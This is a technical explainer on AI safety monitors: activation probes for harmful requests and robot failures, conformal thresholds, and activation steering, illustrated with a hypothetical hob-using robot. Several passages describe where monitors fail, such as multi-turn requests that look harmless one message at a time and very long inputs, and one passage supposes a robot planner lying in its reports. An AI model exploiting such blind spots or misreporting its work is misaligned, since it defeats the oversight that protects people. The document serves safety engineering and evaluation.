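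When the researchers trained the attention probe on long inputs, it missed only 1.34%, but training cost 22 times as much because the activations for a million tokens don't fit in an accelerator's memory at once. A robot maker may face the same choice, since a planner that has been working for hours could have thousands of images and tool results in its input by the time someone gives it a dangerous instruction about the hob.

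Even with a better way of combining scores, the new probe missed 26.25% of conversations in which each message looks acceptable and the harmful purpose emerges only over several turns. Every short window of such a conversation may look harmless. For example, an owner might ask the robot to put a towel on the hob's front burner to dry and, ten minutes later, to turn that burner on. The probe's training data included only 41 harmful conversations, compared with 1,928 short harmful requests. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad coverage takes both a suitable design and varied training data.

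### How a single score hid the failure

The researchers ranked the monitors by combining all the error rates into one weighted figure. The linear probe's weighted error was 6.18%, although it missed 99% of harmful requests in long inputs, and the attention probe's was 3.53%. These figures hide the fact that both probes were nearly useless on one kind of input. The new probe's weighted error was 2.64%, and the prompted Gemini's was 2.04%. The paper's text describes the best new design as better than every language model, but two Gemini models rank ahead of it on this measure.

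The weights also determine how the monitor behaves, because the researchers chose each threshold to minimize the weighted error on separate validation data. They counted a false alarm on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as a miss, which makes sense for a chatbot with very many harmless users. In an earlier round, when misses had only a fifth of that weight, the same design missed 39% of harmful conversations instead of 26%, and 10% of harmful requests in long inputs instead of 3%, but its false alarm rate on ordinary requests was 0.21% instead of 0.7%.

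The maker of a robot that uses a hob would weigh false alarms and misses differently from Google. A false alarm that makes the robot look at the burner before turning it on delays it by a few seconds, while a miss can burn down the kitchen. The maker therefore can't use Google's thresholds or its ranking of designs, and it should publish the false-alarm and miss rates separately alongside any combined figure.

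### Asking a second classifier

Prompted Gemini did better than the new probe on conversations but is far more expensive to run on every request. The researchers therefore paired them. With two thresholds, t₀ and t₁, and the probe's score s, the rule is:

- if s ≤ t₀, let the request through;
- if s ≥ t₁, flag it;
- otherwise, ask Gemini.

With t₀ = 0.1 and t₁ = 0.9, for example, a request that scores 0.05 goes through without being sent to Gemini, and one that scores 0.6 goes to Gemini. In the best version, Gemini judged about 8% of requests, and the pair's error was lower than that of either classifier alone. Such a pair can beat Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

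The arrangement helps only when the probe's score is inconclusive. The linear probe gave most harmful requests in long inputs low scores, and a request with a low enough score never reaches the second classifier. PRISM would likewise score "turn on the front left burner" as an ordinary request, so the robot would never run the guard that can detect the towel on the burner. For dangers that the probe can't detect, the maker has to trigger the second check some other way, for instance by running it before every action that produces heat.

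The second classifier also has to be accurate on the cases it receives. The Qwen judges that flagged at least 71% of safe instructions would work poorly with PRISM, because if they received the uncertain requests, most of the safe ones would be refused.

### Which changes to list for a kitchen

Google's results are better evidence than PRISM's, mainly because the researchers specified in advance how the test data would differ from the training data. Even the data for setting thresholds differed from the test data. For ordinary requests, they set the threshold on conversations without code and tested on requests about code. The table shows exactly where the linear probe failed on long inputs.

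The long inputs don't cleanly test how the new probes handle unexpected changes, though, because the researchers designed these probes after seeing the attention probe struggle with length. One competing design came from an automated search that used some long inputs to compare candidates. The results therefore show that engineers can correct for a shift in inputs they know about, but they provide little evidence of how the same probe would perform under a shift nobody anticipated.

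PRISM's biggest weakness is that its score depended on familiar material, and only the balanced test showed how much. The first benchmark contained keywords that hinted at the correct label ("break" appears in 34 content dangers and one safe task), and the second removed those but left others. The researchers also ran PRISM on two further collections of tasks, with accuracies of 92.4% and 82.9%, but they trained it afresh on each. This shows that the training method works on several collections, but a safety case would need evidence on whether a single trained probe does.

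David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, train a probe on all but one of 13 collections of requests, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each collection that contains attacks. They cite an earlier finding that AUROC is 8 to 16 points lower on unfamiliar collections than on familiar ones. A robot maker with 13 test kitchens could copy the method by leaving out one kitchen at a time.

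Their results are another reason to distrust averages. They added a sentence to the end of each request before reading the activations. A sentence asking the model to classify the request raised the average AUROC by up to four points, even when the classes were called only A and B. A sentence asking it to read the message carefully left the average on Llama almost unchanged, but only because gains on some collections offset a fall from 83 to 63 on another.

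*Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that an ordinary typo shifts the activations sharply at the mistyped word and less at later words, and that this shift can make a probe fail even when the model still interprets the request correctly. PRISM reads the last token of the instruction, so a typo in the final word might disrupt it most.

For a probe that screens instructions, the hob's maker could start with this list:

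| Change from the training data | Test for the hob | Closest result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Much longer input | A dangerous request after a full day of images and tool results | Gemini's new probe missed 3%, a simple average 99% |
| Danger spread over several requests | A towel on the burner, then the burner on | Gemini's new probe missed 26% |
| Alarming words in a safe request | "Kill the heat under the pan" | Gemini's new probe flagged 7% of harmless security questions |
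| Familiar words in new combinations | Kinds of hazard left out of training | PRISM's AUROC fell to 0.718 |
| Danger visible only in the room | "Turn on the burner" with a towel already on it | PRISM receives no images |
| Typing or speech-recognition errors | "Turn of the hob" | Typos can break other probes |

An honesty monitor needs much the same list, with false reports in place of dangerous requests. The list should also include changes in lighting or camera position, which have been a serious problem for probes inside the models that control robots' movements.

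Each row needs its own trials and its own figure in the safety case, because a success in one row can't replace a missing trial in another. More than one row can also apply at once, as when an owner mistypes a dangerous request at the end of a long day.

If the probe fails in some row, the maker can exclude those conditions from the operating domain, but only if the robot can detect them. Long inputs are easy to exclude, since simple software can count the tokens and clear old images from the planner's input before it exceeds the tested limit. A towel on the burner is much harder to exclude, because the robot would first have to detect it.

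## Failure probes inside robot control models

The vision-language-action model that moves a robot's arm doesn't write reports that could be honest or dishonest, but its activations may still show that an attempt is going wrong. Several research teams have trained probes to predict failure from these activations. Their results are easier to check than those of honesty monitors because anyone can see afterwards whether the robot completed its task, such as turning off a burner. However, the probes usually did much worse on tasks or camera disturbances that were missing from their training data.

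### How SAFE scores an attempt

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, trained failure probes on three control models: OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀-FAST. At each step of a task, the probe reads activations from the model's final layer, just before the model turns them into a movement, and updates a failure score. The team tried two designs. SAFE-MLP passes each step's activations through a small network that outputs a number p between 0 and 1, then adds up the numbers so far:

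s_t = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_t.

If the first four steps give 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the score after the fourth is their sum, 1.7. The total never falls, so a slip still counts after the robot recovers. SAFE-LSTM uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Its score stays between 0 and 1 and can fall.

Both designs learn from one label per attempt, success or failure. Training pushes the score up at every step of a failed attempt and down at every step of a successful one. If the gripper slips after 20 seconds, the first 19 seconds are labeled as failure too. These labels are easy to collect, but the probe also learns which situations tend to end badly, before anything has gone wrong. In one simulated test, SAFE-MLP flagged 40% of the failures after the first step, when the arm had barely moved. It was probably reacting to the task or the starting position.

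The simulated tests used 18 tasks, and the team kept some of them out of training. The tests on a real arm used 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a lid on a pot, and the team kept three out of training. They collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each real task, so a probe could gain nothing by recognizing which tasks were hard. One of the simulators stops an attempt as soon as it succeeds, so a probe could have identified every failure just by counting steps. To prevent this, the team compared all attempts at a task over the same number of steps.

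| AUROC | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, unseen tasks | Real arm, familiar tasks | Real arm, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.868 | 0.642 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.823 | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.587 |
| Distance to stored examples | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.802 | 0.595 |

The simulated results carried over to unseen tasks fairly well, but those on the real arm did not. One likely reason is that the failures in simulation were more alike. There, π₀-FAST mostly failed when the arm became unstable and moved out of view, and its activations in failed attempts at different tasks ended up close together. The real tasks, which included turning a knob, carrying a pan and wiping a board, were more varied and go wrong in different ways. Gu and colleagues suspect that these failures had no common meaning for a probe to learn.

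### Setting the alarm threshold

A failure score needs a threshold, and Gu and colleagues set theirs with conformal prediction, the method that Kaur and colleagues used to label the steps of a task. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, describe a simple version. Engineers collect n successful attempts that they did not use for training and record the highest score in each. They sort these calibration scores from lowest to highest and use the k-th as the threshold, where

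k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

Here α is the highest false alarm rate they will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose 19 successful attempts to turn off a hob have these peak scores:

0.08, 0.11, 0.12, 0.15, 0.17, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.23, 0.25, 0.27, 0.29, 0.31, 0.34, 0.38, 0.41, 0.47, 0.55, 0.62.

For a false alarm rate of at most 5%, k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest score, 0.62. For 20%, k = 16 and the threshold is 0.41. For 1%, 20 × 0.99 = 19.8, which rounds up to k = 20, but there is no twentieth score. The engineers would need at least 99 successful attempts to set a threshold for that rate.

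The proof in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) relies on a new score being equally likely to fall anywhere among the calibration scores. With one more successful attempt added to the 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest peak. The new attempt sets off a false alarm only if its peak is the highest, so the chance of a false alarm is one in 20.

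The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't cover missed failures, so even a probe that produced random numbers would have it. A maker would be wrong to cite the guarantee in a safety case as evidence that the probe catches failures.

The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 19 attempts that the engineers might have collected, but a manufacturer calibrates once and then sells thousands of robots with the same threshold. If 10% of successful attempts peak above a certain level, the chance that all 19 calibration peaks fall below it is 0.9 to the power of 19, or about 13.5%. So about one manufacturer in seven that followed this rule would ship robots with a real false alarm rate above 10%.

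Gu and colleagues use a version in which the threshold changes during the attempt. At each moment, the threshold is the average score of successful attempts plus a margin. This is necessary for SAFE-MLP because its score keeps rising even when an attempt is going well. The score of a new successful attempt is guaranteed to stay below the threshold from start to finish with a probability of at least 1 − α.

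### When the kitchen changes

The argument about 20 attempts works only if the attempts are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the probability of seeing those scores. Independent attempts under the same mix of conditions are exchangeable, but 19 attempts in a test kitchen and one in a customer's kitchen generally are not.

Suppose the manufacturer moves the robot's camera, which raises the peak score of every successful attempt by 0.2. Three of the 19 attempts in the example would then exceed the 0.62 threshold, a false alarm rate of about 16% instead of 5%. A new room could instead lower every score by 0.2. False alarms would disappear and the guarantee would seem to hold, but the monitor would miss a failing attempt that used to peak at 0.75 and now peaks at 0.55.

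When Gu and colleagues calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on unseen ones, the false alarm rate exceeded its limit on three of their five benchmarks. With Podolinsky and colleagues' probe, thresholds set for a false alarm rate of at most 20% gave 18% to 19% on familiar tasks but 31% to 37% on unseen ones. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that moving thresholds can have another problem. A change in conditions can slow the robot down, so that step 50 of an attempt no longer corresponds to step 50 of the calibration attempts.

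One remedy is to include changed conditions in the data. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added attempts with extra objects, cluttered backgrounds and reworded instructions to both the training and the calibration data for SAFE's probe. On a real arm run by π₀, this raised the probe's F1, which combines the share of failures it flags with the share of its alarms that are right, from 0.41 to 0.54. An alarm on every attempt would have scored 0.73, because 58% of the attempts failed. With π₀-FAST, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for an alarm on every attempt. The probe's scores are averages over nine values of α, so a well-chosen threshold might do better. The added data improved the monitor in both cases, but they restore the guarantee only if they match the mix of conditions in use.

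The hob's maker could get closer to exchangeability by making one attempt in each of 19 kitchens, drawn at random from the homes of likely customers. Those attempts would support a claim about an attempt in the next kitchen drawn the same way, whereas 19 attempts in one kitchen support a claim about further attempts in that kitchen.

### A blocked camera and a shaking one

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested how disturbing the camera image affects OpenVLA. They ran it on five simulated tasks, 20 times per task in each condition. A black rectangle over part of the image cut the success rate from 57% to 17%. They then trained a linear probe to recognize the last steps before a failure.

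At layer 16, the probe's AUROC was 0.972. A comparison method, which adds small disturbances to the image and measures how much the model's chosen movements vary, scored 0.496, no better than guessing. The probe's score measures how well it ranks moments within failed attempts, not how well it would separate failed attempts from successful ones. Moments just before a failure are also rare, which makes a high AUROC easier to reach than a low rate of false warnings. Averaged over the possible detection rates, only about 35% of the moments the probe flagged were in the last 15 steps before a failure.

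The training and test runs also shared their tasks, starting states and random seed. A test run with the same start and the same rectangle over the image may closely repeat a training run. The probe could then do well by recognizing that the run is near the point where the training run failed. Mahato and Ren therefore claim only that the information was readable in these runs, not that the probe can predict failures in new ones.

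Without refitting, the same probe scored 0.689 on images shifted to imitate a shaking camera. This is some evidence that it had learned to detect more than the black rectangle, though it could still be responding to damaged images in general or to the stage of the task. A third disturbance, a change of colours, could not test the probe because all 100 attempts succeeded. That is odd, because 43 of 100 undisturbed attempts failed, and is a reason to treat these success rates with caution.

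Mahato and Ren set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the scores in undisturbed runs exceeded it. The probe gave an average of 3.32 warnings per undisturbed run. A few of those may have been justified, since OpenVLA often fails without any disturbance. But Mahato and Ren counted warnings on the same runs they used to set the threshold, so new runs could easily produce more.

The main problem is that the threshold limits false alarms per step. An attempt has hundreds of steps, so small chances of a false alarm add up, as they do over the tokens of a very long input. Warnings were active only 2.6% of the time, but a robot that stopped at each one would stop about three times per knob. SAFE's calibration avoids this problem because it limits the share of whole attempts with an alarm.

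### Warnings that come too late

An early alarm is useful only if the robot can still recover. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, estimated when recovery became impossible. They saved the simulator's state at many moments in failed attempts, restarted OpenVLA four times from each one with some randomness in its movements, and counted the successes. They defined the point of no return as the earliest tested moment for which no restart from that moment or any later tested one succeeded.

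Their probe takes its input from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the model's activations as a small number of active features out of a large set, here 64 out of 2,048. The hope is that each feature has a meaning people can recognize. Over all moments in the 95 test attempts, the probe's AUROC was 0.81, about the same as with the raw activations. Before the point of no return, it was 0.71.

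| Alarm threshold | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Typical warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Gu and colleagues found a similar trade-off between accuracy and warning time. How much it matters depends on the task. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil needs a warning before its grip fails, but one that has failed to turn a knob can usually try again. An alarm at the very end of that attempt would still come in time to stop a false report, so the hob's maker could accept a later alarm based on more evidence.

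The features may also help engineers find out why a robot fails. The 30 attempts in which one feature was strongest came from four tasks, and 29 of them failed. That feature was usually active when the arm had stalled beside an object. Three other features looked just as closely linked to failure, but the 30 strongest attempts for each came from a single task, putting two coffee pots on a stove. OpenVLA fails at that task 88% of the time, so a feature that only recognized coffee pots would look almost as closely linked to failure.

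The same doubt applies to the probe as a whole. The test attempts came from the same ten tasks as the training attempts, and OpenVLA's success rate on these tasks ranged from 12% to 80%. Those rates imply that a predictor given only the task would have an AUROC of about 0.70 over all 500 attempts, close to the 0.71 that Rogers and colleagues measured before the point of no return. Their probe may have been recognizing tasks, and they didn't run the test on unseen tasks that would be needed to rule this out.

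### Unseen tasks and missed failures

Podolinsky and colleagues ran such tests on a probe for two newer control models. They suspected that a probe trained on SAFE's labels partly learns what a robot looks like after it has failed. They therefore used a Gemini model to mark when each mistake became apparent in videos of the failed attempts, and they trained the probe only on the steps up to that moment.

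The table shows the share of failures that the probes caught before or at the mistake, averaged over false alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Flagging attempts at random would score at most 20%.

| What they left out of training | New probe, familiar tasks | New probe, unseen tasks | Better SAFE design, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tasks | 67.9% | 40.2% | 42.3% |
| Combinations of skill and objects | 67.0% | 47.0% | 46.2% |
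| A whole skill, such as pushing a button | 67.8% | 39.0% | 30.1% |
| One task on a real arm | 47.6% | 25.8% | 25.1% |

The new labels helped most when a whole skill was missing from the training data. On the real arm, neither probe was much better than chance at giving an early warning on a new task, although the small calibration sets make those figures noisy.

The team also replaced the usual conformal threshold with one chosen by a method called Learn-then-Test. Engineers set a maximum false alarm rate and a minimum share of failures to catch early. The method searches for a threshold that meets both targets with 90% confidence, and returns none if the calibration data can't support them. That confidence applies to the specific threshold the manufacturer will ship, which addresses the problem of the unlucky manufacturer.

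With targets of at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% early detection, the method found a threshold in seven of 14 experiments. On familiar tasks, both targets held in all seven. On unseen tasks, the false alarm limit held in five and the detection target in four. Like the simpler guarantee, this one requires exchangeable data. Still, a failure to find a threshold is useful to a robot maker because it shows, before any robot is sold, that the evidence is too weak.

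With limits on both errors, the formula from the section on the Apollo probe also gives a minimum for the share of alarms that are true. In these experiments, about 58% of attempts failed, so at least 71% of alarms should be true. If a robot fails to turn off the hob only once in 200 attempts, the same limits guarantee only that at least 0.9% of alarms are true.

### Unfamiliar conditions and stalled progress

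A monitor could instead look for unfamiliar conditions, as SMIRK's anomaly detector does in cars. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) compared the two approaches on OpenVLA. The researchers changed the camera position, lighting, wording, layout and other conditions in 1,400 simulated attempts, and 751 still succeeded. A robot that stopped whenever conditions were unfamiliar would have stopped unnecessarily in more than half of these attempts.

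A probe on the first image and the instruction separated changed conditions from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.945. Predicting failure was harder. On tasks left out of training, a predictor that combined the kind of change, the movement commands and the activations reached 0.850 after 60 movements. Without the activations recorded during the attempt, it scored 0.791, so most of its ability came from information that simpler software could use. A maker should run this comparison before taking on the extra work of arguing about activations in a safety case.

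Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, need no examples of failure at all. They trained a linear probe on successful demonstrations to read how much of the task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, and compared its reading with the clock:

V = reading − (1 − t / T),

where t is the current step and T is the usual length of the task. If turning off a hob usually takes 200 steps, a quarter of the task should remain at step 150. If the probe reads 0.6, then V = 0.35, and a large V triggers the alarm.

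In simulation, this method separated attempts with disturbed images from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.894 for SAFE-MLP, on kinds of disturbance that SAFE-MLP had not trained on. SAFE-MLP did better on unseen tasks, with 0.917 compared with 0.851 for this method. These figures measure how well the methods detect disturbances, and a disturbed attempt can still succeed.

The progress probe's reading also hardly changed when the team swapped the object named in the instruction for another. If a robot smoothly turned off the wrong burner, such a probe would show it to be on schedule. Retraining with swapped instructions made the probe respond to the wording, but it then tracked progress much less accurately.

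### What a failure probe could support

Researchers can use a power meter to label every test attempt for a failure probe as a success or failure, whereas to label a statement as a lie, they must determine what the model believed.

The moment of failure is harder to label than the outcome. To mark that moment, Gu and colleagues asked people when they would have stepped in, Podolinsky and colleagues used a Gemini model, and Mahato and Ren used simple rules that nobody had checked. For the hob, the maker can avoid the problem by recording whether the alarm came before the planner's report.

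The safety case could then claim that, in kitchens like those sampled, the probe flags at least 90% of failed attempts to turn off a burner before the robot reports the result, and at most 1% of successful ones. If the maker fixed the threshold in advance and the probe flagged all of 22 failures and none of 230 successes, the maker would have 90% confidence in each figure. If the robot failed once in 200 attempts, seeing 22 natural failures would take about 4,400 attempts. Published probes fall far short of this standard on unseen tasks, so the maker would probably have to train one on attempts to turn off burners.

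If the probe met the standard, the robot could check the planner's reports against the probe's output, as with the probes of Kaur and colleagues. This would work whether the planner was mistaken or lying, as long as the control model's activations contained some sign of the failure. They would probably contain no sign of it if the knob turned normally but a faulty valve kept the gas flowing and steam hid the flame.

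A changed camera, an updated control model or a new type of hob would each be a defeater for the claim until the maker repeated the trials. The claim also covers only detection, so the maker needs separate evidence that the robot acts safely after the alarm, especially if it responds by altering the control model's activations.

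## Steering a robot's movements through its activations

Software could change a control model's activations to make the robot move differently, rather than only raise an alarm. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing the activations of neurons linked to words such as "slow" and "up" changed a robot's speed and height. Later results are mixed, and strong steering often stops the robot from completing its task. In a safety case, steering is more useful for experimenting on the model than for protecting people.

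### Finding the neurons for "slow"

Each layer of the language model inside a control model has a part that adds up fixed vectors:

output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₘwₘ.

Each aᵢ is the activation of one neuron and changes with the input, while the vector wᵢ stays the same. Häon and colleagues multiplied a neuron's vector by the weights that the model uses to choose its next token, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score for how strongly the neuron promotes it. One neuron in a version of π₀ gave high scores to "slow", "slowest" and "calm", although the model had learned to output only codes for movements.

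The researchers steered the robot by choosing a group of neurons whose top words matched a concept and replacing their activations with a fixed number between 2 and 20. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 2) and activations 3 and 0.5. Its output is (2.5, 1). If the second neuron is the one for "slow", setting its activation to 10 changes the output to (−7, 20). The activation stays at 10 whether the arm is crossing an empty table or lowering a mug into a microwave.

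This method selects neurons by the words they promote, not by their effect on the robot. For the "slow" group on a real arm, the researchers searched for both "slow" and "safe", and three of the six neurons they chose mainly promoted "safe". The neurons' association with that word is no evidence that the resulting movements are safe.

### What the steered robots did

In simulation, Häon and colleagues steered OpenVLA through ten long tasks. Steering with the "fast" neurons produced 27.73% more movement on average than steering with the "slow" ones. This figure compares the two groups, so it doesn't show how much either changed the robot's normal speed. The standardized effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so in at least one setting the "fast" neurons apparently produced slightly less movement than the "slow" ones.

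The researchers also steered π₀-FAST on a UR5, an industrial robot arm. They had fine-tuned the model on their own demonstrations, which varied in height or speed but weren't labelled for either, so steering only had to bring out behaviour the model had already seen. They compared steering with no steering, with adding words such as "low" to the instruction, and with setting six random neurons to the same value, in ten runs each. The "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and the "slow" neurons the smallest movements, and both had more effect than the added words. The random neurons changed little, which suggests that the choice of neurons matters, although the researchers tried only one random set. The "high" and "fast" neurons also changed little, perhaps because the arm's normal movements were already high and fast.

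At each step of the speed test, the software computed what every version would do, but the arm executed only the unsteered movement. This makes the comparison fair for single steps, but it can't show whether a steered arm would finish the task. Häon and colleagues acknowledge that a group of neurons may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron's effect can differ between models and tasks.

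They also didn't report task success, as Tcheng and Zhu point out in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026). Tcheng and Zhu repeated the height steering on a newer version of OpenVLA and measured both height and task success. With 20 "up" neurons set to 10, the robot carried objects about 7 mm lower on two tasks and 3 mm higher on a third. On the eight tasks other than those first two, its success rate fell from 96% to 63%, and to 2% when they set the neurons to 20. They tested only one group of neurons, so this doesn't refute the result on the UR5, but a maker can't assume the method will work on a different model.

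Small changes to the model's weights, trained to raise the arm, worked better. One change raised the arm by 120 to 135 mm on the two training tasks, with 92% success, but cut success on the other eight tasks to 24%. Another, scaled back to 60% of its strength, raised the arm by 32 mm and kept success on the other tasks at 93%.

### Adjusting the strength during a task

Steering by a fixed amount can lower task success because the right amount changes during the task. In one simulated example, steering raised an arm carrying a mug, but the arm was still too high when it reached the microwave, and it hit the top of the microwave. In others, steering the robot to move faster made it knock over nearby objects.

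Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, therefore measure the arm's height or speed at every step and adjust the steering. With e as the target minus the measured value, the strength is

α = 4e + 0.5 × (sum of e so far) + (change in e since the last step),

kept between 0 and 20. For height, the target is twice the starting height. If the gripper starts at 1 m and is at 1.1 m one step later, e has fallen from 1 to 0.9 and α = 3.6 + 0.95 − 0.1 = 4.45. In a second version, a controller trained by trial and error sets a separate strength for each of ten neurons. Its reward includes finishing the task, and each task has its own controller.

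The table averages the results over four sets of ten simulated tasks.

| From Babu and colleagues | Success, height steering | Average height | Success, speed steering | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 71.37% | 0.79 m | 71.37% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Fixed strength of 20 | 27.37% | 0.76 m | 1.8% | 12.3 cm/s |
| Feedback formula | 71% | 0.79 m | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Trained controller | 73.88% | 0.79 m | 76.12% | 14.2 cm/s |

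The trained controller had the highest success rates, but it hardly changed the arm's average height or speed, even though the target speed was 30 cm/s. Babu and colleagues consider averages a poor measure because the arm spends much of its time low or nearly still. But their preferred measures, which count only movement above a certain height or speed, also hardly changed when averaged over the four sets. The higher success rates may therefore come from the reward for finishing tasks rather than from better control of height and speed. A fixed strength of 5 also kept success at about 71%.

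The trained controller had a clearer effect in a second simulator, where average speed rose from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and the success rate from 40% to 48.9%. All of these tests were in simulation, and none was designed to slow the arm down.

### Making a robot reason before it moves

In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) steered AwareVLN, a model that guides a robot through a building by following written directions. At each decision, the model either writes out reasoning first or chooses a movement immediately. In simulation, it reasoned in 12% of decisions with its usual camera and in 3% with a fisheye camera mounted lower, like the one on the researchers' robot.

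They computed a steering vector the way Li and colleagues did for honesty, by taking the difference between two average activations, in this case for decisions with and without reasoning. They added this vector with strength α at one layer as the model began its answer. For comparison, they added random vectors instead.

| Decisions with reasoning, from Makowski and colleagues | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
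|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning direction | 20% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| Random vector | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

This is good evidence that the direction controls whether the model reasons, but more reasoning doesn't necessarily improve navigation. To test whether it does, the researchers ran more than 40 trials with a real robot in eight places. The robot started each trial unsteered, and it succeeded without steering in 37.2% of them. If an operator saw it make a wrong choice and fail to correct it, or get stuck in a loop, the researchers switched on the steering. Including the trials that succeeded after this, the success rate was 74.4%.

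The percentages are consistent with 43 trials, where 16 succeeded without steering and 16 of the remaining 27 succeeded with it. The researchers don't report giving failed robots a second try without steering. If 37.2% of such retries had succeeded, the overall success rate would have reached about 61%, although a robot stuck in a loop might well have stayed stuck.

A person also had to notice each failure before steering could help. If no one is home, a failure probe would have to detect the failure instead, and such probes often miss failures on unfamiliar tasks. Makowski and colleagues leave automatic triggering to future research.

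### Steering as an experiment

A probe's score shows that a model's activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. If changing the activations along one direction changes what the robot does, and random changes of the same size don't, then that direction influences the robot's behaviour in the conditions tested. A safety case could use this result to support an explanation of why the robot acts as it does.

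Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, show that a robot's goal can be readable at layers where some edits to the activations don't change its task. They used ten simulated tasks in one scene, so only the instruction indicated which task OpenVLA should do. A probe could read the goal well into the network's later layers. Adding a fixed vector to the instruction's activations at layer 8 made the robot do a different task in 12 of 18 attempts. At layers 12 to 20, adding fixed vectors or replacing activations once did so in none of 158 attempts.

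The likely reason is that OpenVLA writes each movement as several tokens, and the unedited instruction can still affect the later ones. When the researchers replaced the activations at all of these tokens at layer 24, the robot switched tasks in 15 of 18 attempts. A failed steering attempt therefore doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information, because the change may have been in the wrong place.

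A change in behaviour can also mislead. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a test in which software fixes a feature at a large value while the model runs. A large enough value can break the model, and a robot with a broken model may also move slowly. In Babu and colleagues' main tests, strong steering for higher speed lowered the average speed, and the robot failed almost every attempt. Engineers should therefore try several strengths and report task success alongside the change they were looking for.

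Suppose the hob's maker has a probe that detects a stuck knob. Engineers could add the probe's direction to the activations while the knob is turning freely. If the arm then lets go and tries again, but doesn't after random changes to the activations, the control model probably uses the direction to decide when to retry. This wouldn't show how often the robot fails to turn off the hob, which the maker would have to measure in ordinary trials.

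### When slower is more dangerous

Steering used as a safeguard changes what the robot does, so it can cause harm as well as prevent it. Suppose the maker steers the robot's arm towards "slow" whenever someone is in the kitchen, because halving the arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. The arm is reaching across the hob when a child runs towards it. The child will reach the arm's path in 1.5 seconds, and the arm has to move 0.6 m to get clear. At its normal speed of 0.5 m/s, it needs 1.2 seconds. If steering has slowed it to 0.3 m/s, it needs 2 seconds and is still 15 cm short when the child arrives.

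Switching off the steering as soon as the child appears may not help. The model on the UR5 produced ten actions at a time, and its training data contained ten actions per second. If a robot completes each batch before running the model again, a change to the activations can take up to a second to affect the arm. During a one-second delay, the slowed arm moves 0.3 m. The remaining 0.3 m takes 0.6 seconds at normal speed, so the arm gets clear after 1.6 seconds, which is just too late. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that delays from safety measures can make a correct decision ineffective.

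The steering could also have no effect, and the arm would then move faster near people than the safety case assumes. Steering could stop the arm above a flame or make it drop a pan. It could also interfere with a failure probe on the same model, because the engineers set the probe's threshold using unsteered attempts.

A conventional speed limit works on the model's output. If the model commands 0.5 m/s and the limit is 0.3 m/s, ordinary software multiplies the command by 0.6. As with the virtual cage, evidence that the limit works only has to cover the software, the motors and the sensors that measure the arm's motion. Evidence for steering, however, comes from trials of the model, which the maker would have to repeat after every model update, as with a probe.

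A crude limit would create the same hazard, since an arm held to 0.3 m/s can't get out of the child's way in time either. But engineers can find this problem by reading the rule, and they can correct it by limiting only movement towards the person:

v · n ≤ 0.3 m/s,

where v is the arm's velocity and n is a vector of length 1 pointing from the arm to the person. If the arm withdraws directly away from the child at 0.5 m/s, v · n is −0.5, which the rule allows. None of these studies found an activation direction that slows an arm only when it approaches someone. Both methods need a sensor to detect the person, so steering doesn't avoid that weakness.

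*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) similarly proposes using the control model only to suggest movements and leaving safety to separate checks, because such a model has no mechanism for withholding an action.

### What a speed limit cannot express

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared steering with limits of this kind. Their method uses a linear probe with weights W and makes the smallest change to the activations that brings its reading back into a permitted range. If the reading r is above the maximum, the change is

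u = (maximum − r) × W / |W|².

If W = (3, 4), the reading is 0.30 m and the maximum is 0.10 m, then u = −0.2 × (3, 4) / 25 = (−0.024, −0.032). Adding u lowers the reading to exactly 0.10 m, but the arm may still rise higher than that, so the researchers also measured how the arm moved.

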